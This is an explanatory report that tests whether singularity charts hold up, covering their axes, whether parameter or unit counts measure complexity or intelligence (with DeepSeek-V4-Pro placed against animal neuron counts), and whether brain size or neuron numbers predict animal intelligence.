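# Does neural network size or complexity predict machine intelligence? The evidence, and the case against singularity charts

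## What do the diagrams show, and what is inferred from them?

A complexity diagram plots the size, computing power or complexity of machines or societies against time and extends the curve toward a threshold, usually the human brain. Since the 1980s, engineers and futurists have used such charts to argue that machines will soon equal the brain and that history is nearing a singularity, a period in which machine intelligence transforms the world faster or more deeply than people can foresee.

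A typical example is *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998), by Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University. Moravec calculated how much computing power $1,000 bought in each of 150 calculators and computers from 1900 to 1997. He measured it in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second, where an instruction is one elementary step of a program. The chart plots this figure against the year, and each major division on the vertical axis marks a thousandfold increase. For most of the century, computing power per $1,000 grew a thousandfold about every twenty years; by the 1990s, it was growing that much every ten. Moravec put the human brain at 100 million MIPS, a figure he scaled up from the retina, and concluded that machines of that power would be cheap in the 2020s.

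### Three kinds of chart

Charts like Moravec's show how much computing power money buys. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose books popularized the idea of a singularity, drew a similar chart from 49 machines. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) extended the curve through the twenty-first century, past the level he assigned to one human brain and the far higher level he assigned to all human brains combined.

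A computer's place on such a chart follows from its specifications, but an animal's place depends on how nerve tissue is converted to computer instructions. Moravec (1998), in *Power and Presence*, rated animals and machines by the smallest general-purpose computer that could mimic the behavior of each. At his rate of about 1,000 instructions per second for every neuron, a housefly with 100,000 neurons ranks equal to a 100-MIPS robot. Machines can also be hard to place. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, rates 3 million MIPS with its special-purpose chess chips and 1,000 MIPS without them.

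Network-size charts show the number of parts in artificial neural networks, the programs behind most of today's AI, and leave out money. One version from the mid-2010s plots twenty networks, from the perceptron of 1958 to an image-recognition network of 2014. Its vertical scale is labeled with animals, from the sponge at the bottom through the roundworm, leech, ant, bee, frog and octopus to the human at the top. On the fitted line, network size doubles every 2.4 years and reaches the human level in the 2050s.

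A neuron is a nerve cell that receives signals from other neurons through connections called synapses. Some synapses excite the cell and others inhibit it, and enough excitation within a short time makes it fire, which sends a signal onward. An artificial unit multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products and applies a simple function to the sum. For example, if the inputs are 2 and 3, the weights are 0.5 and −1, and the function turns negative numbers into zero, then the sum is −2 and the output is 0. If the second weight were +1, the sum and the output would both be 4. Most of a network's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, are weights like these. *Foundations of Computational Agents*, a textbook on artificial intelligence, describes such networks as inspired by the brain's neurons but not as simulations of them.

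Units conventionally stand in for neurons and parameters for synapses, and the gap between a model and the brain depends on which is counted. *A Neural Network* (2023) gives the brain 100 billion neurons and perhaps 100 trillion synapses, and gives GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, about 10 million units and 175 billion parameters. GPT-3 is therefore smaller than the brain by a factor of 10,000 in units, but only about 570 in parameters. Later network-size charts mostly use parameters. Epoch AI's *Parameter Counts in Machine Learning*, which treats the count as a measure of a model's complexity, reports a break in the trend for language models between 2016 and 2018. The doubling time fell from about a year and a half to between four and eight months, though Epoch AI warns that its data are noisy and biased.

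Charts of recent AI systems often use another unit, the FLOP, which is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. FLOP/s is a speed, the number of these operations per second. Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model. A machine that runs at 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s for a day performs about 8.6 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP. Placing a brain on an axis of training compute therefore requires deciding how many years of its activity to count. Moravec's and Kurzweil's axes do not require this decision because they show speeds.

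Milestone charts plot major events in evolution and history, not measurements of machines. In *Countdown to Singularity*, which Kurzweil published in a 2005 book, the horizontal axis gives the years between an event and the present, and the vertical axis gives the years from that event to the next one. An event 1,000 years ago whose successor came 600 years ago would be plotted at 1,000 on the horizontal axis and 400 on the vertical axis. Kurzweil took his dates from sources ranging from a study of carbon particles in Greenland rocks more than 3.7 billion years old to the Computer History Museum's online timeline. The gaps between events shrink toward the present, and he interprets that as acceleration.

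### How the axes shape the curve

Most of these charts have a logarithmic scale on at least one axis, and the same data can look gradual or explosive depending on which axis that is. In exponential growth, the basic case, the increase is always proportional to the amount already there. The computer scientist Ed Felten, in Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, gives the example of a bank account that earns 1 percent a year and so doubles in about 70 years. By the rule of thumb known as Moore's law, computing capacity doubles every 18 months, or grows by about 60 percent a year. Both grow exponentially, but at different rates.

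Equal distances stand for equal amounts on a linear axis, but for equal multiples on a logarithmic (log) axis, so the step from 1 to 10 on a log axis takes as much room as the step from 10 to 100. In a log-log chart, both axes are logarithmic. The table shows a quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every year.

| Year | Quantity | Height on a linear axis 200 mm tall | Height on a log axis (powers of ten) | Position of the year on a log time axis |
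|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.006 mm | 0.3 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.01 mm | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.05 mm | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| 8 | 256 | 0.8 mm | 2.4 | 0.9 |
| 16 | 65,536 | 200 mm | 4.8 | 1.2 |

With linear axes, the curve looks flat for the first eight years and then rises steeply. If the vertical axis is logarithmic and time stays linear, the height rises by 0.3 every year, which makes a straight line. On log-log axes the curve bends upward again, because each equal step to the right covers twice as many years as the step before. A straight line on log-log axes indicates a power law, in which the quantity varies as a fixed power of time. The Technium, an online book in progress by the writer Kevin Kelly, describes exponential growth as a straight line on a log-log graph, but the line is straight only if the time axis is linear.

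Moravec's points curve upward even on a logarithmic scale, which means the growth rate itself has been rising. Kurzweil found the same pattern in his 49 machines, with computer speed per dollar doubling every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. He calls this double exponential growth.

A linear plot also suggests a moment of takeoff. Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, calls it the "knee of the curve" and places the present near it. But the knee's position depends on where the chart ends. If the table's quantity fills a chart that ends in year 16, the curve looks flat until about year 12; if the chart ends in year 8, the curve starts to rise visibly around year 4. Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, grants that an exponential looks the same everywhere and bases his case on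 absolute size instead. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, grew from 10,000 nodes to 80,000, only a few thousand scientists cared. Growth from 10 million to 80 million looks the same on a log plot, but it changed ordinary life.

Whether a reader can justifiably extend a line also depends on the chart's axes. In Washington Monthly's *The Singularity* (2005), the blogger Kevin Drum asked why the log-log milestone chart did not put the singularity in the immediate future rather than 40 years away. Kurzweil answered that only a chart with a linear time axis supports extending the line.

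### Two senses of "singularity"

The word "singularity" entered this debate through an obituary, Ulam's *John von Neumann 1903-1957* (1958). Ulam recalled a conversation with von Neumann about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be "approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race". Later writers, including Kurzweil, quote the phrase as von Neumann's own words, but Ulam presents it as his summary of the conversation and gives no definition or date.

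In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a formula becomes infinite. The fraction 1/*x* equals 10 when *x* is 0.1 and 1,000 when *x* is 0.001, and it has no finite value at zero. A growing quantity can behave in the same way if its doubling time keeps shrinking fast enough. If the first doubling takes six months, the second three months, the third six weeks, and so on, infinitely many doublings fit into a single year. This is called hyperbolic growth. Its simplest equation is d*W*/d*t* = *W*², which means that *W* grows at a rate equal to its own square. Starting from 1, the solution is *W* = 1/(1 − *t*), which becomes infinite at *t* = 1. Exponential growth follows d*W*/d*t* = *W*, and its solution is finite at every date.

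Kurzweil writes that growth rates will stay finite in the singularity but become so steep that the changes will seem to tear the fabric of history, at least to people without technological enhancement. He compares this to the event horizon of a black hole, the boundary that an outside observer cannot easily see past. Density there is finite but high enough to block the view.

Kurzweil's argument doesn't require anything to grow to infinity, so the common objection that nothing real does so doesn't apply to it. But an exponential curve, unlike a hyperbolic one, has no date at which the value becomes infinite. To get a date from an exponential curve, one must first choose a level that counts as transformative, and on most complexity diagrams that level is the brain's.

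Between Ulam and Kurzweil, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge tied the word "singularity" to machine intelligence. In *Technological Singularity* (1993), he remarks that von Neumann seems to have had ordinary progress in mind, whereas he himself considers the creation of greater-than-human intelligence the essence of the event. He based his timing on the steady progress of computer hardware and wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

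### From the curve to the conclusion

Moravec, Vinge and Kurzweil argue in somewhat different ways, and none of them sets out his argument in numbered steps. The full inference from chart to singularity needs five premises.

1. A single number can measure the size or complexity of both machines and brains. Moravec used instructions per second, Kurzweil used calculations per second, and network-size charts use units or parameters.

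2. That number grows along a known curve, and the curve will continue. Kurzweil concedes that any one technology, such as the silicon chip, eventually levels off. He argues that a new technology then takes over, as transistors took over from vacuum tubes, and keeps the overall growth going.

3. Size or complexity determines intelligence. Moravec's evidence is thirty years of robot vision, in which 1 MIPS sufficed to track a white line, 10 MIPS to follow complex gray patches and 100 MIPS to follow a road. In his account AI programs had improved at about the pace at which researchers got access to faster machines.

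4. Equal counts mean equal ability, so that a machine with the brain's number of operations, units or connections can do what a brain does.

5. Once machines pass the brain's level, a process begins that nobody can stop. The British mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, and would set off an "intelligence explosion". Vinge adds that competition would defeat any ban, because each advance in automation brings economic and military advantages that rivals would seize. Kurzweil expects machines at the human level to move beyond it at once, since they can copy learned skills to one another and run on far faster circuits, though he sees the outcome as a merger of people with their technology.

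As stated, the premise about equal ability is stronger than anything the three men wrote. Kurzweil calls hardware with the brain's capacity a "necessary but not sufficient condition" and expects the missing software to come largely from reverse-engineering the brain. Moravec claims that programmers could make a 100-million-MIPS computer think like a human, so they would still have to write the programs. Vinge expected the software to be tricky enough that self-aware machines would arrive only after hardware had substantially surpassed the brain. The crossing point on the chart is a date for hardware, and a reader who treats it as a date for intelligence has to assume either that equal counts are enough or that the software will be ready at about the same time.

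The remaining steps can also hold or fail independently. A count may be measurable but follow no lasting curve, or it may follow one for a century and have little to do with intelligence. Machines might also equal the brain without causing any irreversible change. This report therefore tests each premise separately, starting with what the counts measure.

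## What does counting neurons or parameters measure?

A count of units or parameters measures a network's size. Complexity diagrams often use the same number to measure complexity, but a larger system is not always more complex. A grain of salt has millions of times as many atoms as a bacterium, yet a chemist can describe the salt's structure in one sentence.

### Size and complexity

The best-known mathematical measure of complexity is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given thing. It applies to anything that can be written as a string of zeros and ones, such as a computer file. In symbols, *K*(*x*) = min{ℓ(*p*) : *U*(*p*) = *x*}, where *x* is the string, *p* is a program, ℓ(*p*) is its length in bits and *U* is a fixed general-purpose computer. A string of a million zeros has low Kolmogorov complexity, because the short program "print 0 a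 million times" produces it. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly can't be produced by a program much shorter than the record itself, so its complexity is about a million bits.

By this measure, coin tosses are more complex than a novel that fills the same amount of memory. The physicists Murray Gell-Mann and Seth Lloyd wanted a measure closer to what people usually mean by complexity. They proposed effective complexity, the length of the description of a thing's regularities alone. *Effective Complexity and its Relation to Logical Depth* (Ay, Müller and Szkoła, 2008) defines it precisely, using the analogy of a scientist looking for a theory that explains some data *x*. A theory is a probability distribution *E* over possible strings. *K*(*E*) is the length of its description, and its entropy *H*(*E*) is the average number of bits needed to specify one string once the theory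 is known. A good theory makes *x* a typical outcome, and its total *K*(*E*) + *H*(*E*) is close to *K*(*x*), the length of the shortest description of *x*. The effective complexity of *x* is the length of the shortest good theory. For a million coin tosses, that theory is "a fair coin, tossed a million times", so their effective complexity is very low. The million bits needed to specify the results are part of the entropy and don't add to it.

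Three networks show how far these measures can differ from size. Each has a million 16-bit parameters, so all three would sit at the same height on a network-size chart.

| Network | Size of the file | Kolmogorov complexity | Effective complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weights equal | 16 million bits | Very low | Very low |
| Weights set by coin tosses | 16 million bits | About 16 million bits | Very low |
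| Trained weights | 16 million bits | Anything up to about 16 million bits | Higher the more separate patterns the weights contain |

If all the weights are equal, every unit in a layer receives the same inputs and produces the same output, so a network with one unit per layer could do the same job. Setting the weights by coin toss gives the highest possible Kolmogorov complexity and a useless network. In practice, engineers set the starting weights with a pseudo-random number generator. These weights look just as disordered but have a low Kolmogorov complexity, because a short program and one starting number can reproduce them all.

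Nobody can fill in the last row with exact numbers. No program can find the shortest program for every string, so Kolmogorov complexity is not computable, and neither is effective complexity, as *A Unified Paradigm of Organized Complexity and Semantic Information Theory* (2016) points out. According to *Measuring complexity* (2019), Gell-Mann and Lloyd noted that effective complexity also depends on what the observer counts as a regularity. They also warned that the definition needs extra conditions, in a passage quoted in *Effective complexity of stationary process realizations* (2010): "If we impose no other conditions, every entity would come out simple!"

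Both measures also ignore how much computation it takes to get from the short description to the finished object. DeepMind's 2017 program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, given only the rules. In principle, rerunning its training with the same random numbers would produce the same weights, so their Kolmogorov complexity is at most about the length of the training program. Their effective complexity is no higher, although the network plays far better than any person. *A Unified Paradigm of Organized Complexity and Semantic Information Theory* makes the general objection that a highly organized object can have low effective complexity if a long computation produced its organization.

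People who chart complexity, whether of machines or of human history, therefore have to plot a stand-in for it. The parameter count is a better stand-in when more of the network does useful work. *Models, Networks and Algorithmic Complexity* (Ruffini, 2016) distinguishes the length of the program needed to specify a network from the complexity of the function it computes, and defines the network's efficiency as the ratio of the function's complexity to the program's length. Adding disconnected units to a network makes it longer to specify but doesn't change what it computes. The parameter count is tied to the length of the specification, and a chart of parameters doesn't show the network's efficiency.

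### Why parameter counts are hard to compare

Many recent language models are mixtures of experts. Each layer contains many small sub-networks, called experts, and a routing component sends each token (a word or piece of a word) to only a few of them. The size of such a model can be given as its total parameters or as its active parameters, the ones it uses for any one token. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, lists 1.6 trillion total parameters and 49 billion active ones for the largest model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. According to *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026), Mistral Large 4 also has 49 billion active parameters but only 1 trillion in total. DeepSeek's model is therefore 60 percent larger on a chart of total parameters but the same size on a chart of active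 ones.

Designers can set a network's total and active parameter counts almost independently. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) describes networks that all have 81.8 million active parameters, but whose total parameters range from 81.8 million to 764.6 million.

Whether total or active parameters matter more depends on the ability in question. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, asked language models 1,400 factual questions, from common knowledge to the research fields of little-cited computer scientists. Among mixture-of-experts models, total parameters accounted for 67 percent of the variation in scores and active parameters for 41 percent. The total is thus the better guide to how many facts a model knows, although the active count better indicates how much arithmetic it does per token.

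Even the active count depends on which parameters are included and how shared ones are counted. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) reports 3.31 billion active parameters for its model without the input embeddings, the table that turns each token into a list of numbers, and 3.75 billion with them. Many models use a single table for both input and output, and *Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Can Be Strong and Efficient Retrievers* (2026) counts such a shared table once. Image-recognition networks share weights on a much larger scale. A nine-weight filter that slides over a picture of 224 by 224 pixels makes about 450,000 connections but adds only nine parameters. Two synapses cannot share a weight in this way, because each is a separate physical structure.

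Parameters also differ in precision. A 16-bit parameter can take 65,536 different values, and a 4-bit parameter only 16. *Multi-GPU MoE Inference with Adaptive Expert Offloading* (2026) lists DeepSeek-V4-Flash at 284 billion parameters and 145 gibibytes, or 4.4 bits per parameter. Lowering precision leaves the number of parameters unchanged and often reduces performance only slightly. *Efficient Quantization of Mixture-of-Experts with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees* (2026) reports that cutting the expert weights of Mixtral 8x7B, an older Mistral model, from 16 bits to 3 reduced the memory it needed from 96.8 to 19.3 gigabytes and its average score on eight tests from 72.7 to 70.9. At 2 bits, the average dropped to 58.7.

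Engineers can also reduce the number of parameters by pruning, which deletes weights or units that contribute little, or by distillation, which trains a small network to imitate the outputs of a large one. In 2015, Song Han and colleagues pruned AlexNet, an image-recognition network, from 61 million parameters to 6.7 million without loss of accuracy. *Pruning and Distilling Mixture-of-Experts into Dense Language Models* (2026) combines the two methods to turn a model with 30.5 billion parameters into one with 3.3 billion, the same number that the original used for each token.

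Comparisons between different kinds of system are weaker still. Epoch AI calls model size "hardly comparable across domains or even architectures". The largest system in its data, which run to 2021, is a Facebook recommendation system with 12 trillion parameters. Kimi K3, which *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) describes as the largest open-weight release as of July 2026, has less than a quarter as many. Game-playing systems are among the smallest, although Epoch AI's researchers had expected the opposite because playing games seems more complicated.

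### How much a parameter can store

A parameter count measures, at least roughly, how much information a model can store. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, estimated how many bits a language model can hold per parameter. They trained models on random strings, which contain no patterns to learn, because a model trained on ordinary text may complete a sentence it hasn't memorized by having learned the language.

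Each string had 64 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token therefore carried 11 bits of information, and each string carried 704. After training, the researchers calculated how many bits someone with access to the model would still need to write down the same strings. A model that has learned nothing gives every token a probability of 1 in 2,048, so each token still requires 11 bits. If the model gives the correct token a probability of one half, that token requires only 1 bit, and the model has stored the other 10. Adding up the stored bits for all tokens gives the amount of information in the model.

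The models had one to eight layers and between 100,000 and 20 million parameters. They stored small datasets completely. As the datasets grew, the stored information rose to a plateau roughly proportional to the number of parameters, at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the precision from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits, so most of the extra memory stored nothing. At 3.6 bits per parameter, GPT-3's 175 billion parameters could hold about 79 gigabytes, but this is an extrapolation, since GPT-3 is almost 9,000 times as large as the largest model tested.

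The figure of 3.6 bits per parameter is a lower bound, since a better training method might store more, and other experiments give other values. Allen-Zhu and Li, who trained models on invented biographies, found 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training and 1 bit when it appeared 100 times. In their tests, storing each parameter in 8 bits barely changed the capacity, but storing it in 4 bits cut the capacity to about 0.7 bits per parameter, according to *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026). *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used a method close to that of Morris and colleagues, with random labels in place of random strings, and got 0.78 bits per parameter.

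Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, dispute that capacity grows in proportion to the number of parameters. They attribute the earlier results to short training and poorly tuned settings. They trained very small models on up to 49,920 random facts, showed each fact up to 40,000 times, and looked for the narrowest model that could learn them all. The width needed grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts. But their parameter count leaves out the embedding table, which grew with the number of facts in their experiments. Random facts cannot be compressed, so at any fixed precision the total number of parameters must still grow at least in proportion to the number of facts. Their result is therefore better evidence about which part of a network needs to grow than about how much a parameter can hold.

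Bits per parameter also leave out nearly everything people mean by intelligence. Morris and colleagues chose random strings because nothing in them generalizes, so their figure measures rote memory. A network can fill its capacity with random strings and have no skills. Li similarly separates facts, which a model must store one by one, from skills such as reasoning, which better training can fit into fewer parameters. Across 100 open-weight models with known release dates, newer models of a given size held no more facts than older ones, even though small models have improved quickly on reasoning tests. The parameter count is therefore a fair rough measure of how many facts a model can hold, but its relation to skill changes from year to year.

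### More parameters than data points

Statisticians long used the number of parameters to measure a model's complexity because a model with many parameters can fit random quirks in its data along with the real pattern, and then it predicts new cases badly. Textbooks drew the error on new data as a U-shaped curve that falls as a model grows and then rises again. Many networks with more parameters than training examples work well, although this view implies that they should predict badly.

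Training can arrive at a moderate solution even when a model has more weights than training examples. Suppose a model with two weights, *w*₁ and *w*₂, predicts *w*₁*a* + *w*₂*b* from inputs *a* and *b*. Its only training example is *a* = 1, *b* = 1, with the correct answer 2. The weights 1 and 1 fit the example, and so do 101 and −99. For a new input, *a* = 1 and *b* = 1.1, the first pair predicts 2.1 and the second predicts −7.9. Gradient descent, the usual training method, changes the weights in small steps that reduce the error. If both weights start at zero, it changes them by equal amounts, because the two inputs are equal, and it stops at 1 and 1.

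Suppose a second example has *a* = 1 and *b* = 1.1, and its correct answer, 2.1, has been wrongly recorded as 2.3. Only one pair of weights fits both examples exactly: −1 and 3. For *a* = 1 and *b* = 2, these weights predict 5 instead of 3. This problem is worst when the model has just enough weights to reproduce every error in its data, because no smoother fit is then available. Additional weights would make smoother fits possible again.

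Mikhail Belkin and colleagues described the resulting curve in 2019 and named it double descent. As a model grows, its error on new data falls, rises to a peak near the size at which the model can just fit all its training data, and then falls again. Preetum Nakkiran and colleagues found the same curve in modern image and language networks later that year. To locate the peak, they defined effective model complexity as the largest number of training examples that a training procedure can fit with almost no error, on average. The procedure includes the network's architecture, the training method and the length of training. Longer training raises a network's effective complexity and mislabeled data lower it, without changing the parameter count. Near the peak, adding training data can make a model worse.

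Morris and colleagues restated the condition in bits. In their experiments, double descent began when the dataset held more information than the model could store. They suggest that a model that can no longer store each example separately has to share information between examples, and so starts to generalize. This is still a conjecture, but it fits how companies now train language models. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was trained on 33 trillion tokens, about twenty for each parameter, far more than it could memorize.

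### One machine on an animal scale

People still compare parameters to synapses. 崔 (2026) reported in *2.8万亿！全球参数最大的开源模型发布* that when Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, a company representative compared parameters to the neural connections in the human brain. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is a good test of such comparisons because *DeepSeek-V4* gives the model's full dimensions.

The model has 61 layers. Each layer has one shared expert that is always on and 384 others that the routing component chooses from, and each expert is 3,072 units wide. The model therefore has about 72 million artificial units (61 × 385 × 3,072). Each token passes through the shared expert and six others in every layer, so about 1.3 million units are active per token (61 × 7 × 3,072). This count covers only the feed-forward parts and leaves out the attention layers, which carry information from one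 token to another. Counting conventions differ here too. The same method counts 4.7 million units in GPT-3, about half the figure in *A Neural Network*.

Neuron counts are available for many animals. A honeybee has about 1 million neurons, a mouse 70 million, a cat 1.2 billion and a dog a little over 2 billion. Complete synapse counts exist only for very small brains, such as the fruit fly's, which has about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. To compare a model's parameter count with the number of synapses in a larger animal's brain, one has to assume a number of synapses per neuron. The round figures for the human brain, 100 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, imply 1,000 synapses per neuron.

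| What one counts in DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Number | Equivalent in neurons | Nearest animals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active units | 1.3 million | 1.3 million | Honeybee |
| Active parameters | 49 billion | 49 million | A little below the mouse |
| All units | 72 million | 72 million | Mouse |
| All parameters | 1.6 trillion | 1.6 billion | Between cat and dog |

The same model ranks with a bee or above a cat, depending on whether units or parameters are counted. The totals differ because each artificial unit in this model has about 21,500 weights, while a neuron is assumed to have 1,000 synapses. The model's equivalent number of neurons is therefore some twenty times higher when calculated from parameters than from units. The result depends just as much on the assumed number of synapses. At 10,000 per neuron, also a common estimate, 1.6 trillion parameters correspond to 160 million neurons, slightly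 fewer than a rat has.

The choice of count also changes when a chart's curve reaches the human level. If each count started at DeepSeek-V4-Pro's value and doubled every 2.4 years, the rate on the mid-2010s chart of network sizes, total parameters would match the brain's synapses in about 14 years. Total units would match its neurons in about 25 years, and active units would match them in about 39.

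## Are animals with bigger brains or more neurons more intelligent?

Placing a language model between a cat and a dog is informative about its intelligence only if neuron counts rank the animals' intelligence correctly. Biologists have been looking for a measure that does this since the nineteenth century. They have tried brain size, brain size relative to body size, the number of neurons in the whole brain, and the number in the cerebral cortex, the folded outer part of a mammal's brain. Each measure works for some groups of species and fails badly for others.

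### Comparing unlike animals

A low score on a test can mean that an animal wasn't hungry, couldn't see the colors or had no hands to pull a string. Deaner, van Schaik and Johnson (2006) reduced this problem in *Do some taxa have better domain-general cognition than others?* by comparing only primates, most of which rely on sight and have capable hands, and by pooling many kinds of test. They gathered results from 30 procedures of nine types, covering 24 genera (groups of closely related species). In one procedure, chimpanzees and macaques had to work a piece of food off a bent wire, sometimes by first pushing it away from themselves. In another type of test, the animal could pull only one of several crossed strings, and only one led to food.

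Deaner and colleagues found that some primate genera did better than others overall, and that the great apes outperformed the other lineages. They didn't find different genera coming first in different types of test, as we would expect if primate intelligence were a set of unrelated skills. The researchers still call the idea of ranking animals on a single scale of intelligence "flawed", because species also have abilities that serve one purpose. Clark's nutcracker, a bird of the crow family, can find thousands of seeds months after burying them. Few people could do this, but it hardly makes the bird more intelligent than a person.

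### Absolute brain size

In a follow-up described in the university press release *Bigger is smarter* (2007), Deaner and others tested eight brain measures against the primate rankings. The size of the whole brain and the size of the neocortex, the largest part of the cortex, both predicted the rankings well. Measures that corrected for body size did not. Deaner warned against taking the result too literally, since the sample was small and elephants and whales have larger brains than people.

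In 2014 Evan MacLean and colleagues ran a much wider test, with 567 animals from 36 species. In their cylinder task, an animal first learned to take food from an opaque tube by reaching in at the end. The experimenters then switched to a transparent tube, and the animal failed the trial if it reached straight for the food and hit the wall. In the A-not-B task, the animal found food under one container several times, watched someone move the food to another, and failed if it searched under the first one. Absolute brain volume best predicted success. Brain size relative to the body had no significant effect across the whole sample, though it had some among primates.

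MacLean's team described the tasks as tests of self-control. Beran (2015), in *The comparative science of "self-control"*, objected that self-control usually means giving up a small reward now for a larger one later, and neither task offers that choice. The A-not-B results are especially weak because each animal had only one test trial. *Self-control has a social role in primates, but not in other mammals or birds*, a 2025 reanalysis, found that monkeys and apes were the only group to score above chance on the A-not-B task.

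The clearest counterexample comes from the cylinder task, the better of the two. MacLean's sample had only seven bird species, none from the genus that includes ravens and crows. Kabadayi, Taylor and colleagues repeated the task with five ravens, ten New Caledonian crows and ten jackdaws in *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation* (2016). The ravens succeeded on every trial, as chimpanzees had, although a raven's brain is 14.5 cubic centimeters and a chimpanzee's is 368. Jackdaws scored 97 percent, and gorillas, whose brains are 94 times as large, scored 94 percent.

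Among the ten bird species tested in the two studies, those with larger brains still tended to score higher. Chappell (2016), in *Bird brains*, concludes that absolute size clearly influences performance within a group of related animals but cannot explain differences between groups. Experience may also explain part of the difference. Four of MacLean's seven bird species improved over their ten trials, perhaps because they were learning what a transparent wall is. The birds Kabadayi and colleagues tested had been familiar with transparent objects since they were young.

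A correlation between brain size and test scores also does not show what the extra tissue does. *Sensorimotor Complexity and Cognition as Predictors of Primate Brain Size* (2026) found that brain size predicted sensory, motor and cognitive traits about equally well. Primates with larger brains tend to see better, handle objects more skillfully and solve more problems, so brain size is not a specific sign of intelligence.

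### Brain size relative to the body

A large body has more muscle to control and more skin to receive signals from. *Reconsidering the evolution of brain, cognition, and behavior in birds and mammals* explains that, of two species with brains of equal size, the one with the smaller body should therefore have more capacity left for other tasks. The simplest correction, dividing brain weight by body weight, ranks shrews above people. *Assessing Relevance of External Cognitive Measures* gives a ratio of 10 percent for a shrew and 1.86 percent for a man.

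The psychologist Harry Jerison proposed a better correction, the encephalization quotient (EQ). It divides an animal's brain mass by the brain mass expected of an average mammal of the same weight:

EQ = brain mass / (0.12 × body mass<sup>2/3</sup>), with both masses in grams.

A person with a 1,500-gram brain and a 70-kilogram body has an expected brain mass of about 204 grams and an EQ of 7.4. A five-tonne African elephant has an EQ of only 1.3, although its brain is three times as heavy. EQ became popular largely because it ranks humans far ahead of every other species, so it can't also serve as evidence for that ranking.

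A 2016 study by Sarah Benson-Amram and colleagues provides independent evidence that relative brain size predicts intelligence. They gave 140 zoo animals from 39 carnivore species a latched metal box with food inside. Species with larger brains for their body size opened it more often. The best-known counterexample is the capuchin monkey, which has a higher encephalization quotient (EQ, a measure of relative brain size) than a gorilla. *A Comparative Perspective on the Cerebello-Cerebral System and Its Link to Cognition* points out that gorillas nonetheless have greater cognitive ability.

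The problem may be the exponent. *A farewell to EQ* compared males and females of the same primate species to estimate how much extra brain a larger body requires, and found an exponent of about 0.27 instead of two-thirds. The table applies both exponents to four animals, with the human value set to 1. It assumes typical body masses of 3 kilograms for the capuchin and 120 for the gorilla.

| Animal | Brain mass | Relative brain size, exponent 2/3 | Relative brain size, exponent 0.27 |
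|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 1,500 g | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Capuchin | 67 g | 0.36 | 0.10 |
| Gorilla | 490 g | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| African elephant | 4,619 g | 0.18 | 0.97 |

The smaller exponent, 0.27, correctly puts the gorilla well ahead of the capuchin, but it also makes the elephant almost equal to a person. Nobody derived that exponent for elephants, so this result doesn't refute its use among primates. It does show how much a ranking by relative brain size depends on one disputed number.

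Body size alone accounts for more than 90 percent of the differences in brain size between primates, according to *Whatever you want*, a study of why research on primate brain evolution so often gives inconsistent results. Because so little variation remains after correcting for body size, small errors in the correction can change which species seem to have unusually large brains for their size.

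### The total number of neurons

Two brains of the same weight can hold very different numbers of neurons. Since 2005, the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues have counted neurons with a method called the isotropic fractionator. They grind brain tissue in detergent, which breaks up the cells but leaves their nuclei intact, and stir the result into an even suspension. A dye makes the nuclei glow under a microscope, and an antibody marks the ones that belong to neurons. The researchers count the nuclei in a few small samples and use those counts to estimate the total for the whole volume.

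This method produced the widely quoted figure of 86 billion neurons for the human brain. In 2009, Frederico Azevedo and colleagues studied the brains of four men aged 50 to 71 and found an average of 86.1 billion neurons, with a standard deviation of 8.1 billion. In 2025 the mathematician Alain Goriely re-examined the figure and argued that the evidence doesn't justify such precision. With four brains and that much spread, the 95 percent confidence interval for the average is about 73 to 99 billion, and the sample can't represent women or younger adults.

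This uncertainty hardly matters for complexity diagrams. If network size doubles every 2.4 years, as on the mid-2010s chart, raising the human level from 73 to 99 billion neurons delays the date when networks reach human level by about one year. Deciding which neurons to count matters more. Only about 16 billion human neurons are in the cortex, and using that number instead of 86 billion brings that date forward by almost six years.

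Herculano-Houzel had proposed that ability increases with the combined number of neurons in the cortex and the cerebellum, a densely packed structure at the back of the brain that helps coordinate movement. In *The elephant brain in numbers*, Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014) cut the right half of one African elephant's brain into 381 pieces, counted the cells and doubled the result. This gave 257 billion neurons, three times the human figure. If the total determined intelligence, elephants would be far more intelligent than people.

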